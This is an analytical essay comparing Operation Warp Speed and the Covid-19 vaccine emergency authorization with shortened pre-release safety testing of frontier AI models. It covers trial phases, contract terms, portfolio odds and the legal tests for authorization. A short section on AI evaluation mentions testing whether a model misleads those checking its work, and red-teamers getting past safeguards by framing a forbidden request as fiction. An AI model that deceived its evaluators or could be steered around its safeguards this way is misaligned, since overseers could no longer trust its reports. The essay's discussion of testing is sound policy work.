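# Operation Warp Speed and emergency use authorization as precedents for shortened AI safety review

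## What was shortened in 2020, and what AI safety review means

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government programme that funded and coordinated the development of Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests from May 2020 to February 2021. During a declared emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which lets people use a medical product it has not approved, or use an approved one in a new way. In 2020 the FDA authorized a Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, a process that ordinarily takes ten years or more.

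Companies that build AI systems test them for dangers before release, and some governments now take part. The testing takes time, and a government that urgently wanted a new system during a war or a wave of cyberattacks might want to shorten it. The vaccines of 2020 are an obvious precedent. Whether the precedent fits depends on what the United States shortened, much of which was not safety review.

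### The ordinary route of a vaccine

A developer starts by choosing a target, usually a protein that the immune system can learn to recognise, and designs a candidate vaccine around it. Tests in cells and animals follow. Before the first injection into a person the developer must notify the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Then come three phases of trials in people, each larger than the last, and finally an application for a full licence, in which the FDA examines the trial results together with the manufacturing process. Krammer (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines in development*, gave typical durations for these stages:

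| Stage | What happens | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work | Researchers choose a target and design candidates | Years |
| Preclinical work | Animal and toxicology studies; design of the production process | 2–4 years |
| Phase 1 | Fewer than 100 volunteers; a first look at safety and dose | 1–2 years |
| Phase 2 | Dozens to hundreds of volunteers; immune response, dose, common side effects | 2 years |
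| Phase 3 | Usually thousands of volunteers; does the vaccine prevent disease, and how safe is it? | 2–3 years |
| Review | The regulator decides on the licence | 1–2 years |

That comes to 15 years or longer. Other estimates differ, partly because they do not all cover the same parts of the process. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the whole process at about ten years or more. *COVID-19 vaccines* (Kashte, Gulbake and colleagues, 2021) gives about 30, 32 and 30 months for the three trial phases, or more than seven and a half years in total, compared with Krammer's five to seven. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* cites published estimates of 10 to 15 years for trials and approval alone. Times for individual vaccines vary even more. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, mumps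 took four years, rotavirus fifteen and varicella (chickenpox) twenty-eight. "About ten years" is therefore fair only as an order of magnitude.

Vaccine development takes so long partly because researchers cannot get some evidence early. In a Phase 3 trial, investigators randomly assign volunteers to the vaccine or a placebo and then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. A licence application also typically includes at least six months of safety follow-up after the last dose. But these waits do not add up to a decade.

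Much of the rest is caution about money. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the programme, reports that two vaccine companies said the usual one-step-at-a-time order is in part a way to limit financial risk, because every phase is costly, especially the late ones, and each gives a better idea of whether the next will succeed. The caution is justified, since by the figures in *From Bench to the Clinic*, only about a third of the vaccine candidates that enter trials reach the public, and only 58 per cent of those in Phase 2 go on to Phase 3. A company that built its factory before seeing the Phase 3 results would quite often have built it for a vaccine that failed. So companies wait for the results and check again that there is still a market before they build.

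This kind of delay protects investors more than patients, though the order of the phases does protect volunteers. A bad reaction that turns up among 50 people in Phase 1 can stop a vaccine before 30,000 people receive it.

### The calendar of 2020

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, scientists at the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the sequence of their vaccine, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The vaccine used messenger RNA, a molecule that carried instructions for the body's cells to make the "spike" protein on the surface of the virus, so that the immune system would learn to attack it. Moderna finished the first batch for trials on 7 February and shipped it to the NIH on 24 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March,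 63 days after the design was final.

Those nine weeks replaced stages that normally take years, and Operation Warp Speed, which the government announced only on 15 May, played no part in them. Earlier research made this speed possible. Scientists knew from work on vaccines against SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses, that the spike protein was the right target, and Krammer describes the exploratory stage as essentially omitted for this reason. Experience with the vaccine technologies also helped. One company told GAO that none of its more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies on the same technology had raised a safety concern, and that it therefore saw no need for separate animal studies specific to Covid-19 before going ahead.

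Moderna began Phase 2 in May and Phase 3 on 27 July. The Phase 3 trial was the first efficacy trial under Operation Warp Speed, according to *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020), an announcement from NIAID, the NIH institute that had helped to develop the vaccine. The plan was to enrol about 30,000 adults at some 89 sites, with priority for places where the virus was spreading fast. The speed of such a trial depends on how many people fall ill, so the same trial would have taken longer in a year with few infections.

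The first vaccine the FDA authorized came from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. Pfizer announced early results on 9 November and applied for an EUA on 20 November. By then its trial had recorded 170 cases of Covid-19 that counted towards the result, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group, which the FDA reported as 95 per cent effectiveness. The agency's panel of outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, exactly eleven months after the sequence became public, and the first Americans outside the trials received it on 14 December. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine on 18 December.

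### The programme and the permission

Operation Warp Speed and the EUA served different purposes. Operation Warp Speed spent about $13 billion by the end of 2020 so that companies could act sooner than a prudent business would, but it had no power to authorize a vaccine. The EUA did not fund or speed up laboratory work, but it allowed a vaccine to be given to the public before the record required for a full licence was complete.

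Two companies' histories show that funding from Operation Warp Speed was separate from authorization. Pfizer received the first authorization, although the programme had given it only a conditional order for doses and no development money. AstraZeneca took programme money for its vaccine but never got American authorization for it.

By a rough estimate, the EUA saved at least four months of follow-up, plus whatever extra time a complete licence review would have needed. When the FDA decided, participants in the Pfizer trial had been followed for a median of two months after their second dose, while GAO gives six months or more as typical for a licence application. Four months is a long time in a pandemic that was killing thousands of Americans a day, but it is small next to the difference between ten years and eleven months. Most of the saving came earlier, from older science and overlapping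 work. Operation Warp Speed's share is harder to estimate, because Moderna was already testing its vaccine in people two months before the programme existed and Pfizer worked largely independently of it.

### Frontier models and their testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so it loses the label when better ones appear. A single general-purpose model can write software and answer questions about virology, whereas many older AI systems did one job, such as reading X-rays.

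Developers train such models on enormous quantities of text and other data rather than programming each ability by hand, so they have to test a new model to learn what it can do. Sometimes they find abilities that nobody intended, and some of these may be dangerous.

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before people outside the developer can use it. To test capabilities, testers might check whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or could itself break into a well-defended computer network. To test behaviour, they might give the model a long task and some freedom, then check whether it follows its instructions and whether it misleads the people who check its work. Testers also try to get past the safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. The developer can then use the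 results to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, or hold it back.

The developer normally does most of this testing. It knows the model best and has the fullest access to it, but it also has a commercial reason to finish quickly. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, have less stake in the result but usually depend on the developer for access. Governments also test models, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Legal requirements for testing differ by country. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 sets apart a class of "covered" frontier models, using a classified threshold of cyberattack capability.

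### Four ways of saving time

To say that somebody "accelerated" a review can mean at least four things, and they carry very different risks.

*Running steps in parallel* means starting one step before the last has finished, without skipping any. Vaccine companies began large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still going on. They overlapped the trials too, and GAO found that every company that had started Phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing Phase 1. The main risk is financial, since finished doses are wasted if the trial fails. But some of the risk fell on the first volunteers. At least half of the companies in the programme told GAO that they had not completed certain animal studies of safety and efficacy before Phase 1, and relied instead on data from related vaccines or ran the animal studies alongside the human ones. Krammer therefore slightly overstated the case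 when he wrote in September 2020, before any American authorization, that "no corners have been or should be cut" on safety. All six companies did, however, collect early safety data from a small number of people before moving to large trials.

The equivalent for AI would be to test unfinished versions of a model during training, so that most results are ready when training ends. But the finished model may be able to do things the tested versions could not, so testers would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

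*Making the reviewer faster* shortens the time officials take to judge the evidence without reducing the evidence itself. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use* that the decision came three weeks after the companies' request and one day after the advisers' vote. An ordinary licence review can take a year or two. Faster review was not the only difference, because the FDA was also judging a shorter record than a licence application contains. An AI testing institute could speed up its reviews by hiring more staff and buying more computing power, so that tests that used to take a month would take a week.

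*Accepting less evidence* means that the reviewer approves a product while some of the usual proof is still missing. The FDA did this when it issued the EUA with two months of follow-up. It acknowledged that it could not yet determine how long protection would last and had no evidence that the vaccine stopped people from passing on the virus. The manufacturer was to continue its trial and provide the missing data later. A government could likewise allow the release of a frontier model after a short set of automated tests for the worst dangers, leaving slower work by human experts until the public is already using the model. Users would then carry some of the risk, and how well the arrangement worked would depend on whether the remaining tests were finished.

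*Skipping review* means putting a product into use before anyone outside the developer has checked it. No Covid-19 vaccine reached the American public this way, although the FDA did let some Covid-19 tests onto the market before reviewing them. The closest vaccine case is Sputnik V, which Russia approved on 11 August 2020, before the Phase 3 trial had begun. This was not a complete skip, because Russian officials had results from small early trials, and a month later only small amounts of the vaccine had gone to people outside the Phase 3 trial. With AI, the clearest example would be a head of government ordering the armed forces to put a new model into service during a cyberattack and waiving all testing.

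One decision can mix several of these. The authorization of 11 December 2020 combined a faster reviewer with less evidence, after a year of parallel work. Parallel work and a faster reviewer can, if done well, leave the final evidence about as good as it would have been anyway. Accepting less evidence weakens the basis for the decision, and skipping review leaves the public relying on the developer's word. Operation Warp Speed mostly paid for parallel work, so it is a weak precedent for waiving the testing of an AI model.

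## How public money and parallel work saved time

On 12 April 2020, Robert Kadlec, the federal official in charge of preparing for health emergencies, and Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, sent a memo to Alex Azar, the Secretary of Health and Human Services. It proposed a "Project Warp Speed" that would make enough vaccine for every American who needed it and give the public broad access by October 2020. They modelled it on the Manhattan Project because they wanted a single authority over work then scattered across agencies and companies.

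The plan reached the press at the end of the month, when Jacobs and Armstrong (2020), in *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine*, gave the goal as enough doses for most Americans by the end of the year. According to a New York Times report that KFF Health News summarized, some officials were telling the president that an unreasonably short deadline might produce a faulty vaccine. The official goal was a little slower, with the first of 300 million doses available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine development at the drug company GSK, became the programme's chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, head of the Army's supply command, ran its operations.

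### Choosing the candidates

Officials wanted candidates that already had strong animal data or early human data. According to GAO's February 2021 audit, a candidate also had to be able to enter Phase 3 between July and November 2020, and its maker had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. These conditions left little room for basic research. Robertson (2023), in *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*, likewise concluded from a meeting with the programme's former leaders that the approach suits only problems for which the fundamental research already exists.

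The programme backed six main candidates, two from each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA (mRNA). Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson) and AstraZeneca used a harmless carrier virus to deliver the spike protein gene into cells. Novavax and Sanofi (working with GSK) used the protein itself, together with a substance that strengthens the immune response. Only the protein method had already been used in a licensed vaccine.

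Backing several candidates makes sense because each will probably fail. If *n* candidates each succeed independently with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each has a 30 per cent chance, backing six instead of one raises the chance of getting a vaccine from 30 to 88 per cent. The sixth candidate adds five percentage points. If having a vaccine early is worth $100 billion to the country, those five points are worth $5 billion, more than twice any company's first production award.

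Vaccines do not fail independently, however. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, allowed for this in a model that they updated through 2020 to advise governments. In the model, a candidate succeeds only if four things go right:

- A vaccine against the virus is possible at all (90 per cent, in their August 2020 estimates).
- The broad technology works (80 per cent for those they considered established, 60 per cent for mRNA).
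- The particular version of the technology works (80 per cent).
- The candidate itself gets through its trials and into large-scale production (50 per cent for one already in Phase 3).

For an established technology, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28.8 per cent, close to the 30 per cent used above. For mRNA, it is 21.6 per cent. The economists counted carrier viruses as an established technology. This was generous, since GAO notes that no licensed vaccine had used the type of carrier virus Janssen and AstraZeneca chose.

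If no vaccine can work against the virus, all six candidates fail together, and a basic fault in mRNA would stop both Moderna and Pfizer. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose all six are in Phase 3 with the same 28.8 per cent chance, and that candidates using the same technology also share the same version of it:

| How the six candidates are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
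| Fully independent | 87% |
| Two from each of three technologies | 77% |
| All from one technology | 57% |

With the lower estimate for mRNA, the mixed portfolio falls to 74 per cent. So the simple formula is too optimistic, but spreading the money across technologies makes up for much of the loss from correlation.

The FDA authorized three of the six by the end of February 2021, starting with the two mRNA vaccines, which had lower odds of success in the model. Ahuja and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated the chances or that the world may have been lucky, and one pandemic is not enough evidence to tell which.

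### Trials and factories

Besides overlapping their trials, companies shortened the pauses between them. One company told GAO that it would normally spend about six months reviewing Phase 2 data before starting Phase 3, but took three weeks for Covid-19. Another skipped the search for the smallest effective dose. It chose a dose that volunteers tolerated and that seemed most likely to work, and accepted that it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary.

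At-risk manufacturing saved time later in the process. Suppose a factory takes six months to prepare and authorization is four months away. A company that waits for authorization will have its factory ready in ten months, whereas one that starts now will have it ready in six. The early start shortens the wait between authorization and large-scale vaccination by four months, but the trial takes just as long and the regulator sees the same evidence.

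Companies seldom do this on their own because the gains go mostly to other people. A vaccine that arrives three months early lets schools and restaurants reopen, but its maker earns only the price of the doses, which cannot rise far in a pandemic without public outrage. Governments had previously subsidized late-stage vaccine work for similar reasons. Gavi, an international body that finances vaccines for poorer countries, had paid Merck $178 million to stockpile an Ebola vaccine.

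A government can take over the risk by paying for the factory whether or not the vaccine works, which economists call push funding, or by promising to buy doses if the vaccine succeeds, which they call pull funding. Ahuja and colleagues argue for relying mainly on push funding when a government wants many companies to build at once. Suppose two companies each need a $1 billion factory, one with a 50 per cent chance of success and the other with 25 per cent. Reimbursing both costs $2 billion. If the government pays only for success, the stronger company needs a prize of $2 billion to break even and the weaker one needs $4 billion. A government that cannot tell them apart must offer $4 billion to both, and would pay $3 billion on average.

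If push funding covers the full cost of a factory, even a company with no realistic prospect of success will accept it. The economists therefore recommend covering somewhat less than the full cost and adding a reward for speed.

### The contracts and the totals

The American contracts came fairly close to this advice but varied a good deal by company. The terms below come from GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Each award was for an initial 100 million doses.

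| Company | Award | When the government paid | Position in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after FDA authorization | Authorized in December |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | Authorized in December |
| Janssen | $1 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | Authorized in February |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | At milestones | Phase 3 results, but no request to the FDA |
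| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | American Phase 3 trial under way |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | In Phase 2, after weak early results |

The five companies paid at milestones could collect money before the FDA had authorized anything. Even if the government ended Janssen's contract early, it would owe the full price of every finished dose. The government still had some protection, because it could stop work on a failing candidate and pay only for the work already done. Officials could also enter all five companies' factories to check on production.

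Moderna also received $430 million in April 2020, mainly for trials. Its production contract combined milestone payments with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021, which it did. Pfizer's contract was purely an advance purchase, at $19.50 a dose compared with Moderna's $12.25 before the bonus. Pfizer presumably charged more partly because it would have received nothing if its vaccine had failed.

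Published totals for the programme range from about $10 billion to more than $20 billion, mainly because they count different things at different dates. The initial funding was about $10 billion, drawn from the relief act that Congress passed in March 2020. The $18 billion often quoted for October 2020 seems to have been the enlarged budget rather than the amount spent on the six vaccines, as is sometimes reported, since GAO found that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of December. By mid-March 2021, after further orders, the total was at least $20 billion. The six awards in the table add up to only about $8.75 billion because they exclude most of the development money and all the later orders.

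Published figures can differ even for a single contract. Moderna's is reported as $1.2 billion without the bonus and $1.53 billion with it.

### What the early capacity was worth

The best-known estimate, by a group of economists including Susan Athey and Michael Kremer, is in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021). They valued the capacity to make three billion courses a year at $17.4 trillion worldwide, where a course is the full set of doses for one person. That is more than $5,800 a course, when governments were paying between $6 and $40. They assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for deaths and lost schooling.

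The $17.4 trillion is the value of having the vaccines at all, so it doesn't show how much paying for them early was worth. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists, gave a more useful comparison in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), where he wrote that advance commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they raised capacity from two billion courses to three. Whether they did is uncertain, because nobody knows how much capacity companies would have built without them.

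Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the vaccine capacity built before approval was worth about $390 billion to the United States alone, compared with building none, because it would move the end of mass vaccination from October to July 2021. Building as much as they recommended would have moved it to March and added another $167 billion in value.

These figures deserve some caution. The economists had urged governments to make this kind of investment, so they were partly judging their own advice. Their model also assumes that the harm stops once 70 per cent of people are vaccinated, which proved too optimistic. But it also assumes that treatments and other measures would already have halved the harm by the time vaccines arrived, and the economists later admitted that this made the benefits look too small. Even if the true figure were several times lower, it would still far exceed the $13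 billion committed by the end of 2020.

### Supplies and soldiers

Funding alone could not fix shortages of manufacturing materials. Representatives of one factory told GAO that they were waiting four to twelve weeks for items that used to ship within a week. The government responded with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets federal agencies move their orders to the front of a supplier's queue. By December 2020, officials had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies.

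Giving some orders priority delays others. Janssen warned that the ratings could create shortages of other life-saving medicines, and federal officials reported that they were beginning to crowd out makers of other treatments and of the seasonal flu vaccine. The Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that worldwide demand was the main cause. Even so, the ratings may have harmed patients with other medical needs, and the economists' estimates don't include that harm.

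The military mostly did practical work. Army engineers oversaw construction at the factories, and the Defense Department lent 16 people to do quality control at two plants that could not hire fast enough. Officials arranged visas for the foreign technicians who had to install equipment. Commercial carriers delivered doses to sites the states had chosen.

### What went wrong

Merck, which had received $38 million, abandoned both of its Covid-19 vaccines in January 2021 after they produced weak immune responses in early trials. Sanofi's candidate did not protect older people well enough in early tests, and in December 2020 the company postponed it to late 2021. Some failures are expected in a portfolio, and these used money and time but did not put a bad vaccine into general use.

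The trouble at Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer in Baltimore, was less excusable. Janssen and AstraZeneca both relied on Emergent to make the active ingredient of their vaccines for the American market. In March 2021 the public learned that ingredients from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of Janssen's large enough for up to 15 million doses. The company was short of trained staff, and the Defense Department's quality-control people were still working there that month.

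Quality checks caught the bad batch, and the FDA had not yet authorized the plant to supply the public. But the programme had let two of its candidates depend on that one plant, even though it had chosen candidates partly so that they would not fail together. A portfolio model that sorts vaccines only by technology leaves out this kind of shared risk.

The first weeks of vaccination also went badly. In October 2020 Azar had predicted 100 million doses by the end of the year, but the government later cut that target to 20 million. By 6 January 2021 it had distributed about 17.3 million doses, and health workers had recorded giving only 5.3 million of them. State and local officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would come or when. Federal planners had worked mainly with the states and left out many of the local health departments that would run the clinics. On 15 December,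 a day after the first injections, the government announced $140 million of the $340 million for state and local preparation.

Production, at least, recovered. Companies released about eight million doses a week until mid-February, then about 24 million a week through the end of March.

Pfizer's role in Warp Speed is also disputed. After the company's results came out in November 2020, Vice President Mike Pence credited the administration's partnership with industry. Pfizer's head of vaccine research had just said the company was never part of Warp Speed, and a spokeswoman then clarified that it was part of the programme as a supplier. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he had refused development money to spare his scientists the bureaucracy. Its partner BioNTech did take €375 million in public money in September 2020, but from Germany.

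Operation Warp Speed probably did more to increase the number of Pfizer doses than to bring forward the first one. Pfizer had begun its work months before the American order and would have borne the loss if the vaccine had failed, so it is hard to credit the programme with the science or the trial. But a guaranteed sale of $1.95 billion makes building a factory less risky, and Pfizer later received priority ratings for supplies too. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the company itself argued that earlier investment in its supply chain could have increased production sooner.

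### Who carried the risk

Operation Warp Speed mainly moved financial risk from companies to taxpayers. If Moderna's vaccine had failed, the government would have lost much of what it had paid, and nobody would have received the vaccine outside a trial. The FDA still decided whether to authorize vaccines. Marks had helped to plan the programme while running the FDA's vaccine centre, which looks awkward. But the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that the agency had drawn "a very bright line" between itself and Warp Speed, and that its role was to give technical advice.

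Paying for a factory early does not in itself lower the standard of safety. The United States could have built the same factories and still required a full licence before anyone received a dose, in which case vaccination would have started later with a larger stockpile. But some of the parallel work changed the risks for trial volunteers, and a government that has already bought hundreds of millions of doses has a reason to hope regulators will allow their use.

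The government can also stop taking such risks. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, by then under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper airway infections. In the simplified portfolio above, spreading the six candidates over two technologies instead of three lowers the chance of at least one success only from 77 to 73 per cent. Dropping mRNA would probably do more harm by slowing development, since both vaccines the FDA authorized in 2020 used it.

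## The legal test for emergency use, and the evidence vaccines had to show

The FDA's power to authorize unapproved products comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code. Congress first passed it in November 2003, for military emergencies only. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 extended it to civilian emergencies.

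The main fear at the time was a biological or chemical attack. In early 2005 the FDA issued its first EUA, which let the Defense Department offer troops a voluntary anthrax vaccine. A federal court had already stopped the department from making the injections compulsory. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, the FDA issued EUAs for antiviral drugs, tests and masks. The H1N1 vaccines did not need EUAs because the FDA could license them as new versions of the seasonal flu vaccine.

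Across five crises before Covid-19, the FDA issued EUAs for only a few dozen products, according to *Because No One is Immune to the Law*, a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It then issued more than 600 for Covid-19, including three for vaccines. It had never before issued an EUA for a wholly new vaccine offered to the general public.

### From emergency to authorization

The government must make two decisions before the FDA can authorize a product for emergency use. First, a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security can make this determination for a feared attack on the country, the Secretary of Defense for a danger to the armed forces, and the health secretary for a public health emergency. A formal finding by Homeland Security that a particular agent is a "material threat" also meets this requirement.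 Second, the health secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations for some type of product. For Covid-19, Health Secretary Alex Azar made the determination on 4 February 2020 and the declaration for drugs and vaccines on 27 March.

A potential emergency can be enough to justify emergency use. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page still lists as current some H7N9 bird flu tests that the agency authorized in 2013 and 2014 in case of an outbreak. According to HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026), the Secretary of War (formerly the Defense Secretary) determined in July 2026 that there was an actual or potential military emergency, and on 31 August the health secretary issued a declaration allowing EUAs for battlefield painkillers.

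Next, a manufacturer or a government agency asks for an EUA. The FDA acts on the health secretary's behalf. Where feasible, it must consult the heads of the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, together with the official in charge of emergency preparedness. In 2020 that official was Robert Kadlec, who had helped to propose Operation Warp Speed. The FDA can then authorize the product only if it makes four findings:

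1. The agent behind the emergency can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. On all the scientific evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against the disease.
3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The second finding requires little evidence. The FDA must consider data from well-controlled trials only "if available", so it could in principle authorize a product based on laboratory results and a few patients' histories. In March 2020 it authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 on limited evidence, then revoked the authorization in June.

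Under the fourth finding, an approved alternative rules out an EUA only if it is also "available". The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine a full licence in August 2021 but kept the EUAs for other Covid-19 vaccines in force, partly because there was not enough licensed vaccine for everyone who was eligible.

A court challenge to the FDA's judgement is unlikely to succeed, because Congress left these decisions to the agency's discretion. But the FDA must still publish each authorization and explain its reasons.

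### Conditions, and the duty to inform

An EUA comes with conditions. As far as practicable, the FDA must make sure that health workers and recipients know that the product has only emergency authorization, what its significant benefits and risks are, how much is still unknown about them, and what the alternatives are. It must also arrange for people to monitor and report harms, and require the manufacturer to keep records that the agency can inspect. It may limit who can distribute or receive the product, or require that more data be collected.

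The FDA must ensure that people offered a product under an EUA are told of "the option to accept or refuse" it and of "the consequences, if any, of refusing". The consent rules for clinical trials do not apply, because people who receive the product are not legally research subjects. The wording on refusal caused a dispute in 2021, when employers and universities began to require vaccination. Opponents argued that nobody could lawfully require a product that people had a right to refuse. The Justice Department concluded that the law gave people a right to information and did not forbid such requirements.

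The FDA may set conditions that make things easier for a manufacturer, such as waiving or relaxing its usual rules on good manufacturing practice if the emergency warrants it.

### Raising the bar for vaccines

A low bar makes some sense for a drug that doctors give to dying patients, who may have little to lose. Most people who receive a vaccine are healthy, and many would never have become seriously ill. If a vaccine harms one recipient in 10,000, giving it to 200 million people harms 20,000 of them.

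The FDA made much the same distinction when it told companies what it expected of a Covid-19 vaccine. It published this guidance on 6 October 2020, after what RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) called a clash over its contents. In the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the agency replaced "may be effective" with at least one well-designed Phase 3 trial showing safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". Its main requests were:

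- an efficacy of at least 50 per cent;
- a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose;
- well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for serious harms for at least a month after the last dose;
- generally, five or more severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group;
- data from at least three production batches at each factory, to show consistent quality;
- a plan to look actively for deaths, hospital admissions and other serious harms among people vaccinated under the EUA.

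The efficacy requirement came from June 2020 guidance on full licences. Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the rate of disease in a trial. If the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size, it is 1 − *v*/*p*, where *v* and *p* are the numbers of cases in the vaccine and placebo groups. Pfizer's result was 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent.

A vaccine could reach 50 per cent in a small trial by luck, so the FDA also asked for the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 30 per cent. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If a trial records 20 cases among the vaccinated and 40 in the placebo group, the estimate is 50 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent interval goes down to about 15 per cent, and the vaccine fails. With 60 and 120 cases, the estimate is the same, but the interval goes down only to about 32 per cent, and the vaccine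 passes. A vaccine that only just reached 50 per cent would have needed a trial with roughly 150 cases, while a highly effective one could pass with far fewer.

The FDA also promised to bring each application to an open meeting of its outside advisers and to post the briefing papers online at least two business days earlier. Section 564 does not require such meetings. They let independent scientists question the data in public before the agency decided, which mattered in an election year when many Americans doubted that the decision would be scientific.

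The 2020 guidance was not binding. Congress had not changed the statute, and the FDA stated in the guidance that companies could use another approach if it satisfied the law. The agency replaced the document twice in the first half of 2021, the second time with *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021). The stricter standard of 2020 was therefore a policy of the people then running the FDA, and future officials could lawfully authorize a vaccine on much less evidence.

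### Why two months

When a trial has a median follow-up of two months, half of its participants have been followed for less than that. Two months was a compromise. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020) stressed that confidence in an authorized vaccine would depend partly on how long investigators had followed the participants.

The FDA wanted to wait partly so that it could see reactions that begin weeks after an injection, as KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) reported. Experience with older vaccines suggested that most of them would appear within two months. After the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, for example, most of the extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, began within about six weeks.

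Another reason was to check that the protection lasted. An injection activates the body's general defences, which may briefly prevent many infections. The FDA wanted to count cases after this period, when protection would have to come from the immune system's specific memory of the virus.

The agency was also worried about enhanced respiratory disease, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse, which is why it required severe cases. An experimental vaccine against RSV, another respiratory virus, had caused this in the 1960s. If a vaccine has no effect on severe disease and the groups are equal in size, each severe case is equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance that the first five all occur in the placebo group is (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent. Such a split is therefore fairly good evidence that the vaccine isn't making the disease worse, at least in the first few months.

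Following the same volunteers for another four months would have done little to reveal very rare harms, because detecting them depends more on the number of people than on the number of months. If none of *n* vaccinated people has a particular reaction, its probability *p* is probably below about 3/*n*, since (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 5 per cent at roughly that value. In a trial of 30,000 people, half of them vaccinated, investigators could easily miss a reaction that affects fewer than one person in 5,000. The rare side effects that doctors found in 2021 emerged only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

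The two-month rule seems to have delayed the first vaccine only slightly. Pfizer applied 11 days after announcing its early results, so the rule cannot have held up the application for longer than that once the company knew the vaccine worked. The delay might have been longer if the trial had produced its result sooner.

### What was still missing from a full licence

A company seeking a full licence must show that its vaccine is "safe, pure and potent". The table compares the requirements for a full licence with the legal minimum for an EUA and with what the FDA asked of Covid-19 vaccines.

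| | Legal minimum for an EUA | EUA for a Covid-19 vaccine | Full licence for a Covid-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Reasonable to believe it "may be effective" | At least 50% in a Phase 3 trial | At least 50% in a Phase 3 trial |
| Safety follow-up | No fixed period | Median of two months | Typically six months or more |
| Manufacturing | FDA may waive the usual rules | Detailed data from every factory | Complete review |
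| Public meeting of advisers | Not required | Expected every time | At the FDA's discretion |
| Duration | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it | The same | No fixed end |

The efficacy threshold is the same in the last two columns, so the evidence in December 2020 mainly lacked longer follow-up. FDA slides on its vaccine policy listed three subjects for that follow-up to cover before a licence: protection against the most severe disease, a possible risk of enhanced disease as immunity faded, and longer-term safety. The first authorization also left out children under 16, and there was little evidence about pregnant women.

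The FDA licensed Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over on 23 August 2021, about eight months after the EUA. By then investigators had followed about 12,000 vaccinated participants for at least six months, and measured efficacy was 91 per cent. The agency had also completed its manufacturing review. It did not hold an advisory meeting on the application, as it had for the EUA, so the licence received less public scrutiny in that respect.

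Authorizing a product early can make it harder to collect the evidence that was postponed, and the FDA never got some of the missing vaccine evidence in the form it wanted. The agency had asked companies to continue their placebo-controlled trials for as long as feasible. But it is hard to ask volunteers to go without a vaccine that is available, and within months Pfizer and Moderna were offering theirs to people in the placebo groups. After that, researchers had to study fading protection mostly by comparing people who had chosen to be vaccinated with people who had not, or people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late. These comparisons are useful but weaker, because the groups may differ in other ways.

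### The British and European routes

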